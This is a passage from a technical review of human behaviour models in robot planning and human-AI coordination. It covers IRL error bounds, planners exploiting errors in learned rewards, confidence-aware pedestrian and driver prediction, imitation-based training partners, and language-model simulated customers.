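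Their positive theorem excludes these spikes. It requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, by at least some constant c, for both the model and the person. It also requires the recordings to identify a single best set of parameters, which sets aside the ambiguity of IRL. If θ* stands for the true parameters, θ̃ for the inferred ones, and D for the average divergence over the states the person visits, then

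average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

Suppose the driver deciding whether to yield does so 80 per cent of the time, but the model would predict 74 per cent given her true costs. The divergence is about 0.01. To match her behaviour, IRL has to raise the difference between her costs by 0.34, which is its error. If the possible parameters keep the probability of yielding between 20 and 80 per cent, c is 0.16, and the theorem limits the error to 0.35. If they allow probabilities up to 99 per cent, c falls to about 0.01, and the limit rises to 1.4. The guarantee is therefore weak for people who nearly always do the same thing, because their behaviour hardly changes with their reward.

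The condition can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is best for low and high values of the reward parameter but not for values in between, so the log-probability has two peaks.

They also derive limits on D for particular mistakes, such as a false belief about what actions do. These limits shrink in proportion to the mistake but can be too loose to use. For their grid tests, which have five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the limit is 75,000 times the error in the believed probabilities. An error of 0.001 therefore gives a limit of 75, although even a model that picked among the five actions at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

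Their experiments are more encouraging than these limits. In grids and in Lunar Lander, smaller errors in the human model went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. In one test, they recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, trained a program to imitate them, and inferred the position of the landing pad from the program's play. The inference improved steadily as they mixed more of the imitation into a model that had assumed near-optimal play. But this mixing moves the model directly towards the program that produced the play. Researchers who add one psychological effect at a time can't be sure that each addition brings their model closer to real people in the same way, and Milli and Dragan's example showed that a model can predict behavior better and still lead to worse inferences.

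A robot can misjudge what a person wants if its model leaves out the kind of mistake she makes. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to the reward at the bottom of a grid because the one at the top is too far away for her to consider. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational infers that the top reward can't be much larger than the bottom one. In the paper's simulations, inference was far worse when the robot wrongly assumed noisy rationality than when it knew about the person's irrationality.

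None of these results sets an upper limit on how much reward a robot loses. Hong and her co-authors measure error in the reward parameters because a new environment can magnify a small difference between two reward functions, and no general limit on performance is possible without knowing where the robot will use the reward.

### Why planners find a model's errors

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score. That score can be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates it, so searching through more plans also finds more of the model's errors.

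Suppose that waiting is worth 1 point and the robot knows this. Every assertive manoeuvre is worth −1, but the robot's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. If the robot considers one assertive manoeuvre, that manoeuvre has a 16 per cent chance of looking better than waiting. If it considers ten, with independent errors, the chance that at least one looks better is 82 per cent, and with a hundred it is close to certain. The model is equally accurate in all three cases, but the robot is more likely to choose badly when it considers more options.

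Assertive merges are especially vulnerable to errors in the human model, because the model learned from little data on them and the robot's reward is highest where the model predicts that people will give way.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect of a different kind of error, one in the robot's own learned reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Their experiments include no person whose actions the robot has to predict. The robot learns its reward from comparisons between pairs of recorded movements. At each step, the planner generates 256 variations on a plan from a policy that imitates demonstrations, scores them with the learned reward, and averages them, giving more weight to those that score well. A harder search puts more of the weight on the top plans. The planner had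 an exact simulation of the physics, so only the reward was wrong.

| Simulated task | Source of the reward | True score, gentle search | True score, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 300 human comparisons | 851 | 216 |
| Opening a drawer | 500 synthetic comparisons | 707 | 504 |
| Sliding a plate | 500 synthetic comparisons | 950 | 436 |
| Running | 2,000 human comparisons | 480 | 262 |
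| Running | True reward | 884 | 980 |
| Hopping | 2,000 human comparisons | 468 | 356 |
| Hopping | True reward | 575 | 396 |

In the running task, searching harder helped with the correct reward but hurt with a learned one. In the hopping task, it hurt with both, so the learned reward can't fully explain the harm there. In a window-opening task, searching harder helped even with a learned reward.

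When the planner used the reward learned from 300 human comparisons, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 hard-search runs, although the policy it started from opened the drawer every time. The same reward had agreed with 97 per cent of the human comparisons held back for testing. That test used recorded movements, but the planner needed the reward to rank its own candidate plans correctly. The reward learned from 500 synthetic comparisons was 88 per cent accurate on held-back pairs, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true scores.

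Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on the damage. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scoring errors across N candidate plans. If the planner spreads its weight equally over the best k of them, then

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ · √(N/k − 1)

where both gains are relative to the average candidate. Suppose the predicted scores of 256 plans follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and σ is 0.5. The best quarter of the plans have a predicted gain of about 1.27, and the most the errors can take away is 0.87, so a gain of 0.4 is certain. The single best plan has a predicted gain of about 2.8, but the errors could take away 8. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the predicted scores, no choice guarantees a gain, and the safest course is not to search.

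This inequality applies to any set of plans with wrong scores, including scores that are wrong because the robot has mispredicted a driver. The measured losses don't carry over in the same way, because they come from small simulated tasks, mostly with 10 or 20 runs per condition, and the two researchers supplied the drawer comparisons themselves. The paper is a preprint submitted for publication.

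Adding comparisons of the planner's own movements helped most. When these made up half of the 500 synthetic comparisons for the drawer, the hard-search score rose from 504 to 834. The equivalent for a human model would be to check its predictions on manoeuvres that the robot plans to make. This works for overoptimistic errors, because the robot tries the manoeuvre and the prediction turns out to be wrong, but not for overpessimistic ones. Swamy's network kept predicting that the driver would not make room, because the robot never tried to merge ahead of her.

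### Where the model has to be accurate

Since no model will be right about everything, researchers have to decide which errors to fix. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that a model needs to be most accurate about whatever most affects the interaction's success, judged by safety, performance and the person's satisfaction. A robot handing a person a dish, for example, needs a detailed model of how her arms move. It doesn't need that detail when they make tea together, though she does have to understand its movements quickly.

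The behaviour a person prefers is only part of what she is capable of. A robot's plan will annoy her if it requires her to brake a little harder than she likes, and may cause a crash if it requires her to react faster than any human can. A model can therefore be quite inaccurate without doing harm, as long as she can manage the responses it predicts and doesn't mind them.

Markkula and Dogar think a simple model may be enough for following another car in a lane, provided that it sometimes reacts late or brakes too hard. If it never does, an autonomous car that relies on it won't be defensive enough. Merging probably requires much more. The model driver would need to have consistent goals, signal her intentions through her indicators or lane position, and respond to other drivers' signals. These are hypotheses, and the paper reports no experiments.

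To test such hypotheses, they propose removing one feature of the model at a time and checking whether interactions change, both in simulation and with people who interact with the model. The results may not carry over to other tasks. Jiang and colleagues found that the relationship between a model's realism and its usefulness for training a robot differed between motorway driving and handing over objects.

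Markkula and Dogar apply the same reasoning to black-box models. A network trained on enough traffic may capture everything that matters for a merge, but a low average error doesn't show that it does. Researchers first need to find out which reactions the merge depends on, then test the network on those.

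## Detecting a poor model during the interaction

Engineers can't test a human model on every driver in advance, but a robot can check its model at every step by comparing what it predicted the person would do with what she did. If she keeps doing things that were unlikely under the model, the robot can lower its confidence in the model and plan more cautiously around her.

### Turning surprise into doubt

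*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses β, the consistency parameter of the noisily rational model, to detect a poor model during the interaction. When β is zero, the model makes every action equally likely, so it contains no information about the person.

Fisac and colleagues interpret a low β as a sign that the model fits the person badly, whereas researchers usually take it to mean that the person is irrational. For example, someone who walks around a coffee spill seems to choose a poor route if the robot doesn't know about the spill. Their robot therefore keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it after each of the person's actions, as the probing car does with its belief about a driver's attention.

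Suppose a robot is merging and considers only two values of β, 1 and 0. Yielding is worth 1.39 points more to the other driver than not yielding, as in the earlier example, so the model predicts that she will yield with probability 0.8 if β = 1 and 0.5 if β = 0. The robot starts with a trust of 0.9 in the β = 1 version, and then she refuses to yield. A refusal has a probability of 0.2 under that version and 0.5 under the uninformative one, so the robot compares 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 with 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Its trust falls to 0.18/0.23, or about 0.78, and two more refusals would lower it further.

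| Refusals so far | Trust in the model | Predicted chance that she yields next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

If the robot merges only when the chance that she will yield is at least 70 per cent, it gives up after the second refusal. A robot with complete trust in its model would still predict an 80 per cent chance after the third refusal and would keep trying.

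A long record of good predictions can slow this process. If the driver had first yielded 20 times in a row, she would have to refuse 13 times before the robot's trust fell below one half. Fisac and colleagues therefore move the belief slightly back towards equal probabilities between updates, which gives recent actions more weight than older ones.

The robot predicts a cloud of possible positions for a pedestrian. It starts from where she is, works out the probability of each next step, and repeats this from every position she might have reached. The cloud is a narrow strip leading to her destination when confidence is high, and it spreads out as confidence falls. The planner rejects any route with a point where the chance of a collision exceeds 1 per cent, so a wider cloud usually makes the robot keep more distance.

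### Tests with recorded walks and in a shared room

Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people making 48 walks in three set-ups. They replayed the walks while a simulated four-rotor drone flew to a target. They compared the adaptive robot with one whose confidence in its human model was fixed high (β = 10) and one whose confidence was fixed low (β = 0.05).

| What the robot did not know | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
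|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Similar for all three robots | Similar for all three |
| That she would avoid a coffee spill | Adaptive robot stayed further away than the others | Adaptive robot was fastest |
| That she would return to her starting point | Similar for all three | Adaptive robot was several seconds faster |

These results favour adapting, since the adaptive robot gained time or distance when the model was incomplete and lost nothing when it was complete. However, Fisac and colleagues give no collision rates, and the recorded walkers couldn't react to the drone. The drone's planned speed was also at most 0.25 metres per second in each direction, about a quarter of walking pace.

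In the coffee test, the doubtful robot surprisingly came closer to people than the adaptive one, possibly because a wider cloud of predicted positions has less probability at its centre. In the drone's room, which is 3.66 metres wide, the drone has to stay out of a 30-centimetre square around the person. If she were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the chance of her being too close would be only about 0.7 per cent wherever the drone was, so it could fly anywhere without breaking its 1 per cent limit. If the square were 7 centimetres wider, the chance would exceed the limit and the drone could not fly at all. Doubt therefore makes a robot cautious only if its designers choose the limit and the safety margin well.

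*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to two drones flying around two people. The drones predict each person separately and ignore how people respond to one another. The researchers hypothesize that such responses would look like a poor model fit, which would automatically widen the predictions.

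Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding trial in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. They put a mobile robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people, who walked between random goals. Robots in earlier demonstrations had to move slowly because predictions took so long. Lu and colleagues simulated 8,192 possible futures for each person in parallel on a graphics processor. A ten-step prediction took 0.008 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for a basic version on an ordinary processor. The robot averaged 0.7 metres per second with one planner and reached 1.1 with another.

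At first, the robot was too cautious around several people because their predicted positions covered most of the free floor. The researchers then ruled out fast movements by anyone the camera detected as stationary. This frees up space but leaves the robot poorly prepared for someone who suddenly starts moving.

They also observed near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. They don't say how many, and they didn't compare the method with a robot that used fixed confidence. The trial therefore shows that the method can run fast enough for a crowded room, but provides little evidence about how safe it is there.

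A robot's caution also depends on how it combines the risks from several people. Bajcsy and colleagues treat people's positions as independent, so if five people each have a 9 per cent chance of colliding with the robot at some point on its route, the combined risk is 38 per cent. Lu and colleagues use only the highest probability at each position, which in this example is 9 per cent, just below the 10 per cent at which their planner adds a large penalty.

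### Choosing among learned types of person

In the three-refusals example, the predicted chance of yielding can't fall below 50 per cent, however often the driver refuses. The robot can become unsure that she will yield, but to learn that she won't, it needs another model to switch to.

Suppose the robot also considers a stubborn driver, who yields only 10 per cent of the time. It initially assigns a probability of 85 per cent to the trusted model, 10 per cent to the uninformative one and 5 per cent to the stubborn one. After the driver refuses to yield three times, the probability of the stubborn model rises to 65 per cent, and the predicted chance of yielding is about 28 per cent.

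Designers can write such types by hand, as Sadigh and colleagues did for distracted drivers, or learn them from data. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, learned them from 18 people who placed screws for a robot to drill. The participants first swapped roles with the robot to show it when they wanted the drilling done. An algorithm grouped their 54 demonstrations by which actions tended to follow which, and found two types. "Safe" people wanted all the screws in place before any drilling, while "efficient" people wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as it was placed. When the researchers left each person out of the training data in turn, the algorithm's labels matched an expert's 96.5 per cent of the time.

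They then used IRL to learn a reward function for each type. These rewards describe what people want the robot to do, so the robot used them as its own objective, weighting each by its belief that the person was of that type. In a second task, where a worker refinished the sides of a box, the robot updated this belief by tracking the worker's hand. The worker moved right and then left, and the robot held the box still until it was confident enough about which side to present.

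The 2015 version of this work, *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* by Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, reports an experiment with 30 people. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used learned types than when they specified its actions themselves. Teams were also more efficient with learned types in trials where people had difficulty specifying the actions. Participants found the robot more responsive with the learned rewards than with a reward an expert had written by hand (p < 0.01 for each result). This is good evidence that learned types can help real people in a task with a few distinct strategies.

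It is less clear what happens when someone fits none of the types. In the 2014 study, Nikolaidis and colleagues simulated people who increasingly placed screws in a random order, and the robot's reward hardly changed, but placement order had nothing to do with the two types. Someone who wanted the robot to drill after every second screw would be a harder test. The probabilities of the listed types always add up to one, so the robot could become almost certain of whichever type fits that person best, even if none fits well.

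Combining the two approaches can reduce this danger. Fisac and colleagues describe a joint belief over β and the person's type or goal, and Lu and colleagues use one over β and goals. If no goal on the list explains where someone is walking, low values of β become more probable for every goal, and the predictions spread out.

### Paying for a better model only when it matters

A robot might already have a better model but not always use it because planning with it is slow. Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, give a simulated car three models of a driver. The fastest assumes that she keeps her speed and direction. The second assumes that she maximises a reward learned by IRL but expects the robot to hold its speed. The third is the best-response model from the 2016 work, in which the driver knows the robot's plan.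 Planning takes about twice as long with the second model as with the first, and about four times as long with the third.

The robot switches to the third model when

estimated gain in reward > λ · extra computing time

where λ is the price the designers put on computing time. To estimate the gain without running the third model, the robot pretends that this model would have predicted exactly what the driver just did. It then calculates how much its own next action, and the reward from it, would have changed. A surprising action therefore leads to a switch only if it matters for the robot's plan.

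Sripathy and colleagues tested this in three simulated scenes, each with 30 different starting positions. In one, the robot had to merge into a gap that was too small unless the driver behind yielded, and only the third model predicted that she would. The switching robot used that model for the merge and then returned to one that needed less computing. It earned almost as much reward as it would have with the third model throughout, and used much less computing overall. With a higher λ, the robot switched later, merged later and earned less reward.

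The simulated driver suited this method because one of the three models predicted her well. If a real driver fits none of them, the method overestimates the gain, because it treats the third model as a perfect predictor. The robot may then switch to a slower model that is no better. The method also considers only the next step's reward, so it can undervalue a manoeuvre whose benefit comes later, such as making room for someone else to merge.

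### People who change their goals or ignore the robot

A model can fit a person well for some time and then stop fitting because she now wants something else. The cooking robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) looks for such changes. If someone who seems to be making a salad picks up chocolate, the robot has to decide whether she has changed her mind and which of her earlier steps are still useful.

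The robot tracks several subsets of the user's past actions, each of which could belong to the dish she is now making. It compares them with a bank of known ways to make 30 dishes. If no subset fits any dish, the robot infers that she has switched dishes. It then searches for earlier actions that fit with her latest one, favouring those that many recipes share. The robot also does the steps common to many dishes itself, leaving her the steps that show which dish she has chosen.

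Ghose and colleagues simulated all 870 combinations of a first and a second dish. When the simulated cook changed her mind, the robot settled on the right dish sooner than one that relied mainly on recent actions, even when she made a mistake in one step out of ten. The only test with a person was a demonstration where one of the researchers switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The robot needs a complete list of goals. It also takes 2 to 5 seconds to choose an action, which is acceptable when people take turns in a kitchen but far too slow for traffic.

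Some people don't respond to the robot at all, either because they haven't noticed it or because they rely on it to avoid them. In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025), the robot has a belief over two types of person. A "concerned" person heads for her goal while keeping away from the robot, and an "unconcerned" person just heads for her goal.

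In both models, half of the probability goes to the single best action, and the other half is spread evenly over all 25 possible movements. The best action has a probability of 0.52 and every other action 0.02. If the two models have different best actions and the person takes the one predicted for an unconcerned person, the robot's belief that she is unconcerned rises from 50 to 96 per cent. But if she does something that neither model predicts, its probability is 0.02 in both, so the belief doesn't change, however strange her behaviour is.

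In an experiment with a real robot and a person walking across its path, the robot distinguished a concerned person from an unconcerned one. By Amiri and Hosseinzadeh's measure, its path deviated 62 per cent more for the unconcerned person, because the robot had to do all the avoiding. They report no collision rate. The robot moved at no more than 0.1 metres per second in each direction, so it had plenty of time to react.

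### Where detection falls short

Low confidence doesn't show what is wrong with the model. A driver who refuses three times may not have seen the robot, may have a lorry close behind her, or may not want to let it in. The robot should signal earlier in the first case, wait for the lorry to drop back in the second, and find another gap in the third, but its trust in the model falls to 0.37 in all three. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh's unconcerned type has the same problem, since a horn would help with someone who hasn't noticed the robot but perhaps not with someone who has. Deliberate probing can distinguish between such explanations only if the robot has a model of each.

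A robot's high confidence in its model can also be misleading. Before a merge, the robot mostly sees the driver following her lane at a steady speed, which almost any model predicts well. The robot's confidence rises, although it has learned nothing about how she reacts when a car cuts in. Both of Swamy and colleagues' models would have passed a check on ordinary driving, even though they led to opposite manoeuvres.

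The robot may have little room left by the time the driver's reaction provides evidence. Lu and colleagues calculate that a person and a robot approaching each other at normal walking speeds come 24 centimetres closer during a tenth-of-a-second delay. If a driver is closing on the robot at 5 metres per second and each refusal takes half a second to observe, observing three refusals shortens the gap by 7.5 metres.

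Observing the driver more often helps only if each observation adds new information. A car that checks ten times a second could count three refusals in 0.3 seconds, before she can move her foot to the brake, and give up on someone who was about to yield. It would be repeating the earlier mistake of treating one person's lapses as independent.

If the robot's confidence in its model stays low for too long, it won't try to merge. Like the robot that used Swamy's network, it then gets no evidence that would correct its pessimistic predictions. If the belief drifts back towards equal probabilities, the robot will eventually try again, but it will have learned nothing in the meantime. Fisac and colleagues suggest using low confidence as a signal to re-estimate the model's parameters. This is more promising for a lasting change, such as people growing used to a robot over many meetings, than for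 a single merge that takes seconds.

### Safety bounds and what they cost

Another response is to plan for the worst case, so that safety doesn't depend on the robot noticing its mistake in time. Fisac and colleagues, and Bajcsy and colleagues, do this for their drones' own movements. Before the flight, a program called FaSTrack calculates how far the drone could stray from any planned path under the worst wind it allows for. The planner then keeps a box of that size around the drone's planned position clear of obstacles.

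The person's movements can only be predicted as probabilities, so the guarantee is only as reliable as those predictions. The 1 per cent limit also applies to each moment of the flight separately. A plan with a 1 per cent risk at each of ten moments meets this limit, although its total risk could reach 9.6 per cent if the moments were independent. Fisac and colleagues accept that this approximation is optimistic, but argue that constant replanning compensates for it.

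A worst-case bound on the person would assume that she can walk in any direction at any time. At 1.42 metres per second, the walking speed that Lu and colleagues use, she could be anywhere within 4.3 metres after three seconds. If she started in the middle of their room, that would cover more than four-fifths of the floor, compared with about 12 per cent after one second. A robot that can stop within a second can therefore still move around the room, provided that standing still counts as safe. Lu and colleagues propose adding worst-case methods to reduce near-misses, but leave this to future work.

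A car halfway into a motorway lane cannot safely stop. Suppose a merge takes three seconds, the robot holds its speed throughout, and the driver behind is initially closing at 5 metres per second. If she brakes steadily so that the two speeds match by the end of the merge, the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres. If she holds her speed, it shrinks by 15 metres, and if she accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it shrinks by 24 metres. To be safe in the last case, the robot must allow more than three times as much space for this shrinkage as in the braking case, and in heavy traffic it may never find such a gap.

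The robot could lessen this drawback by applying the bound only once it can no longer return to its own lane. Until then, it could edge towards the gap and watch the driver. If she has slowed until she is closing at only 1 metre per second, the gap would shrink by at most 12 metres over the next three seconds, instead of 24. The robot would still rely on its model to choose which gap to try, but a wrong prediction at that stage would only cause a delay, and the robot would not commit until the driver had started to make room.

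## Simulated users that imitate people

A robot that discovers halfway through a merge that its human model is wrong has little time to recover. Engineers can also try to improve the model before the robot interacts with anyone. They can fit a program to what people did, rather than infer what people want and assume that they pursue it, and then train or test the robot against that program as often as they like.

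### Simulated users for conversation

Designers of spoken dialogue systems, which are programs that people talk to, needed simulated users early. A system that learns by trial and error needs more conversations than existing collections contain, and collecting and annotating new ones takes time and money, as Pietquin and Hastie explain in a survey of the field.

Most user simulators of the period aimed to reproduce the overall statistics of a reference collection. In *User simulation in dialogue systems using inverse reinforcement learning*, Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues (2011) treated user simulation as imitation and used IRL to do it. Their simulated user imitates people, but it is also an ideal user for any dialogue system whose designers assume the same reward.

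A collection of conversations mixes many speakers, so a simulator fitted to all of it may resemble none of them. Suppose half of the speakers state all their requirements in one sentence and the other half wait for questions. The simulator might state half of the requirements at once, which no speaker did. *Behavior Specific User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* therefore uses IRL to simulate the different behaviours in a collection separately. *Inverse reinforcement learning for interactive systems* (Pietquin, 2013) also applies IRL to grouping users and to cases where the person and the machine adapt to each other.

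### Cooking with people

*Behaviour cloning* imitates people without inferring a reward. It trains a network to predict a person's next action from the current situation. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used it to train programs that cooperate with people.

Carroll and colleagues wanted an alternative to *self-play*, in which a program learns by playing with copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that do very well against experts at Go, but they argue that in competition a person's mistakes don't hurt the program. In one of their examples, a program picks the option that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, the program picks the option that would give both players 8 points if the person also chose well, but she chooses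 badly and both get 1, the worst possible result.

The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it for 20 points. In one of the five kitchen layouts, the cooks have to get past each other in a narrow ring, and in another they do best by passing onions over a counter.

For each layout, Carroll and colleagues kept 12 to 17 recordings of two people playing together and split them into two groups. They cloned a training partner from one group and a test partner from the other. This test is stricter than those with ideal users in the 2016 driving studies, where the simulated driver matched the robot's own model. One agent learned by self-play, one by playing with a changing population of other agents, and one mainly by playing with the cloned training partner.

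The self-play and population agents scored far lower with the cloned test partner than with partners like themselves. They struggled even to match a program that copied human play. The agent trained with a clone did better than both.

The researchers then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three layouts and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was significant over both self-play (p = .01) and population training (p < .01). In some cases, it also did significantly better with a human partner than two people did together. The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the test treats each person's games as independent. It has 224 error degrees of freedom, whereas averaging each person's scores first would have given 57.

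The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In a cramped kitchen, for example, the self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, even when someone stood in the way. People learned to step aside, but the cloned partner couldn't learn. The simulated test therefore made the self-play agent look worse than it was with people.

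Other habits of the self-play agents were harder to work around. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one, and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In the ring, they usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent used both pots and tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

An imitation model can also mislead a planner. Carroll and colleagues built an agent that computes its best actions from an exact prediction of its partner. Its training and test partners were both clones of people playing the same game. The agent did well with the test partner when it planned with that partner's own program, but it got stuck in loops when it planned with the training partner's program.

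### Partners chosen for variety

A clone plays more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with a clone also exposes an agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this variety might explain their result, rather than any resemblance to people. They think this unlikely, partly because population training should also provide variety but didn't solve the problem. They also suggest that a set of inaccurate human models could be good enough for training if the models together cover the range of human behaviour.

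*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) addresses variety directly by training agents on different conventions, which are settled ways of coordinating, such as always going clockwise. The researchers tested four agents with 25 people in the ring kitchen. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and only the agent trained on diverse conventions did better (p = 0.045). A standard correction for testing four agents would raise the p-value to 0.18, so the claim to have surpassed human partners is weak.

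The researchers also examined 5,000 situations that this agent met while playing with people. In 2,349 of them, one convention accounted for more than half of the probability. The other 53 per cent did not clearly belong to any one convention. People may have mixed conventions, or several conventions may lead to the same situations.

Varying the simulated partners helps only if some of them behave as real people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. An agent trained with a pool of partners that all pursued the highest score added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. The researchers conclude that the pool should also contain partners whose preferences lower the score. But designers then have to think of those preferences in advance, much as IRL researchers have to think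 of the right features.

An agent can also adapt to its partner during play, as *CooT* (2025) aims to do. In its human study, each participant played 21 games, one with each of seven agents in each of three layouts. Having the same people play with every agent avoids differences in skill between groups, but people may carry habits from one agent to the next.

### Realistic models and useful training partners

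Jiang and colleagues tested whether the human models that look most like recorded people also train the best robots. In one task, a robot car tries to drive fast and safely on a motorway. In the other, a robot hand reaches for an object that a person is handing over.

For driving, the researchers fitted human models to 40 of the German highD recordings and separate models for testing to the other 20. Three rule-based models combined a standard lane-change formula with one of three car-following formulas. Three others were neural networks that imitated recorded drivers, and two set their accelerations at random. For the handover, the researchers built six models of the giver's hand from 1,281 recorded movements, again using different people for training and testing.

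One of their tests of realism compared how often each speed, acceleration, distance and relative speed occurred in the recordings and in the model's driving. The table's last column gives the average difference as a KL divergence, so a lower value means more realistic driving.

| Driver model | Crash rate | Rate of leaving the road | Difference from recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rule-based models | 0 to 0.06% | 0% | 0.23 to 0.31 |
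| Simple network | 63% | 75% | 0.03 |
| Network that predicts a range of actions | 49% | 41% | 0.10 |
| Network with attention to other cars | 45% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Random | 91% | 52% | 0.05 |
| Random, with wider steering | 98% | 87% | 0.06 |

By this measure, drivers who accelerate and steer at random score as more realistic than careful drivers who follow rules. The measure counts how often a driver travels at each speed or distance, but does not account for whether she brakes at the right moment.

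Jiang and colleagues then trained one robot policy with each model and tested it with all the test models for that task. To see how well a realism measure identifies a good training partner, they picked the model that scored best on the measure and calculated

regret = (best robot's reward − chosen robot's reward) / (best robot's reward − worst robot's reward)

A regret of 0 means that choosing by that measure gives the most useful model, and 1 means that it gives the least useful. The *Fréchet distance* compares the overall distributions of recorded and simulated movements, and *density* is higher when simulated movements fall where recorded ones are concentrated. The researchers calculated both after a network had compressed each movement into a short list of numbers. The ranges come from changing the network's size.

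| Measure used to choose the model | Regret, driving | Regret, handover |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in speed, distance and similar features | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Difference in acceleration | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

No measure worked reliably in both tasks. In driving, the average difference in features was lowest for the simple network, which was also the most useful training partner, with zero regret, even though it crashed 63 per cent of the time. In the handover, the same measure was lowest for a model that reproduces recorded hand movements and looks convincingly human, but this model was the least useful. Its failure does not seem to be explained by the fact that it ignores what the robot does, because a model that moves the hand along an ellipse also ignores the robot and had a regret of only 0.07.

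Jiang and colleagues say that some measures did better than choosing a model at random. However, their figure for random choice is the average regret of all the measures, which may differ from the regret of picking models at random. The comparison therefore doesn't show that any measure is better than chance.

### Training with the wrong drivers

Training the robot with the same driver model used in testing often didn't give the best results. For example, one of the rule-based models uses the intelligent driver model to follow other cars. In tests with these drivers, the robot that had trained with them earned an average reward of 26.9, less than robots trained with either of the other rule-based models or any of the three networks.

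Training with clumsy drivers may prepare a robot better for polite traffic than training with polite drivers, if the lessons carry over, because the robot has more emergencies to learn from. The policy with the highest average reward against polite drivers is by definition the best one for them, but a robot finds it only if it trains for long enough with a good enough learning method. These robots trained for 40,000 steps, and what they learned depended on what happened in that time. Suppose polite drivers cause an emergency once in 1,000 encounters and clumsy drivers cause one in 10. After 2,000 encounters, a robot trained with polite drivers has had about 2 emergencies to learn from, and a robot trained with clumsy drivers has had about 200.

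The other driving results fit this explanation. Robots trained with rule-based drivers tended to do badly with the error-prone networks, but robots trained with the networks usually did well with rule-based drivers. Training with random drivers gave poor results, so difficult behaviour alone isn't enough. Jiang and colleagues hypothesise that the behaviour must also have enough structure for a robot to learn from it. The pattern was less clear in the handover task. If short training is the reason, the advantage of the wrong drivers should shrink with longer training, but the study didn't test this.

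These experiments all took place in simulation. The robot's overall score weights every test model equally, so a quarter of the driving score comes from the two random drivers, even though no car will meet such drivers on a real road. The study shows convincingly that common realism measures are a poor way to choose a training partner for these simulated tests. Researchers would need to test the trained robots with people to find out which partner best prepares a robot for them.

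### Language models that play the user

A language model can simulate many different users, because designers only have to describe a person and ask the model to act as that person. In 2026, two groups compared such simulated users with people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. In these tasks, the customer types requests to a software agent that can change orders or bookings, so neither study tests physical movement or split-second timing.

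For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and assigned each person four of 18 shopping tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the agent throughout. In a separate test without people, changing only the language model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate on all 115 shopping tasks from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent.

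The researchers had grouped the 18 tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They measured the gap between simulated and real customers by

calibration error = Σ wᵢ · | sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated) |

where sᵢ is the success rate at difficulty level i and wᵢ is the share of people's conversations at that level. For American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent never succeeded on the hardest tasks with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent, it succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time with people.

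Part of this gap comes from the method. A task with a true simulated success rate of 20 per cent has a 33 per cent chance of producing no successes in five runs, so some of the "0 per cent" tasks probably had a true rate above zero. The researchers also chose equal numbers of tasks at each level from 0 to 100 per cent, which makes the average simulated success rate 50 per cent. The average with American participants was 45.2 per cent, so the simulated customer matched these participants much more closely overall than at particular levels.

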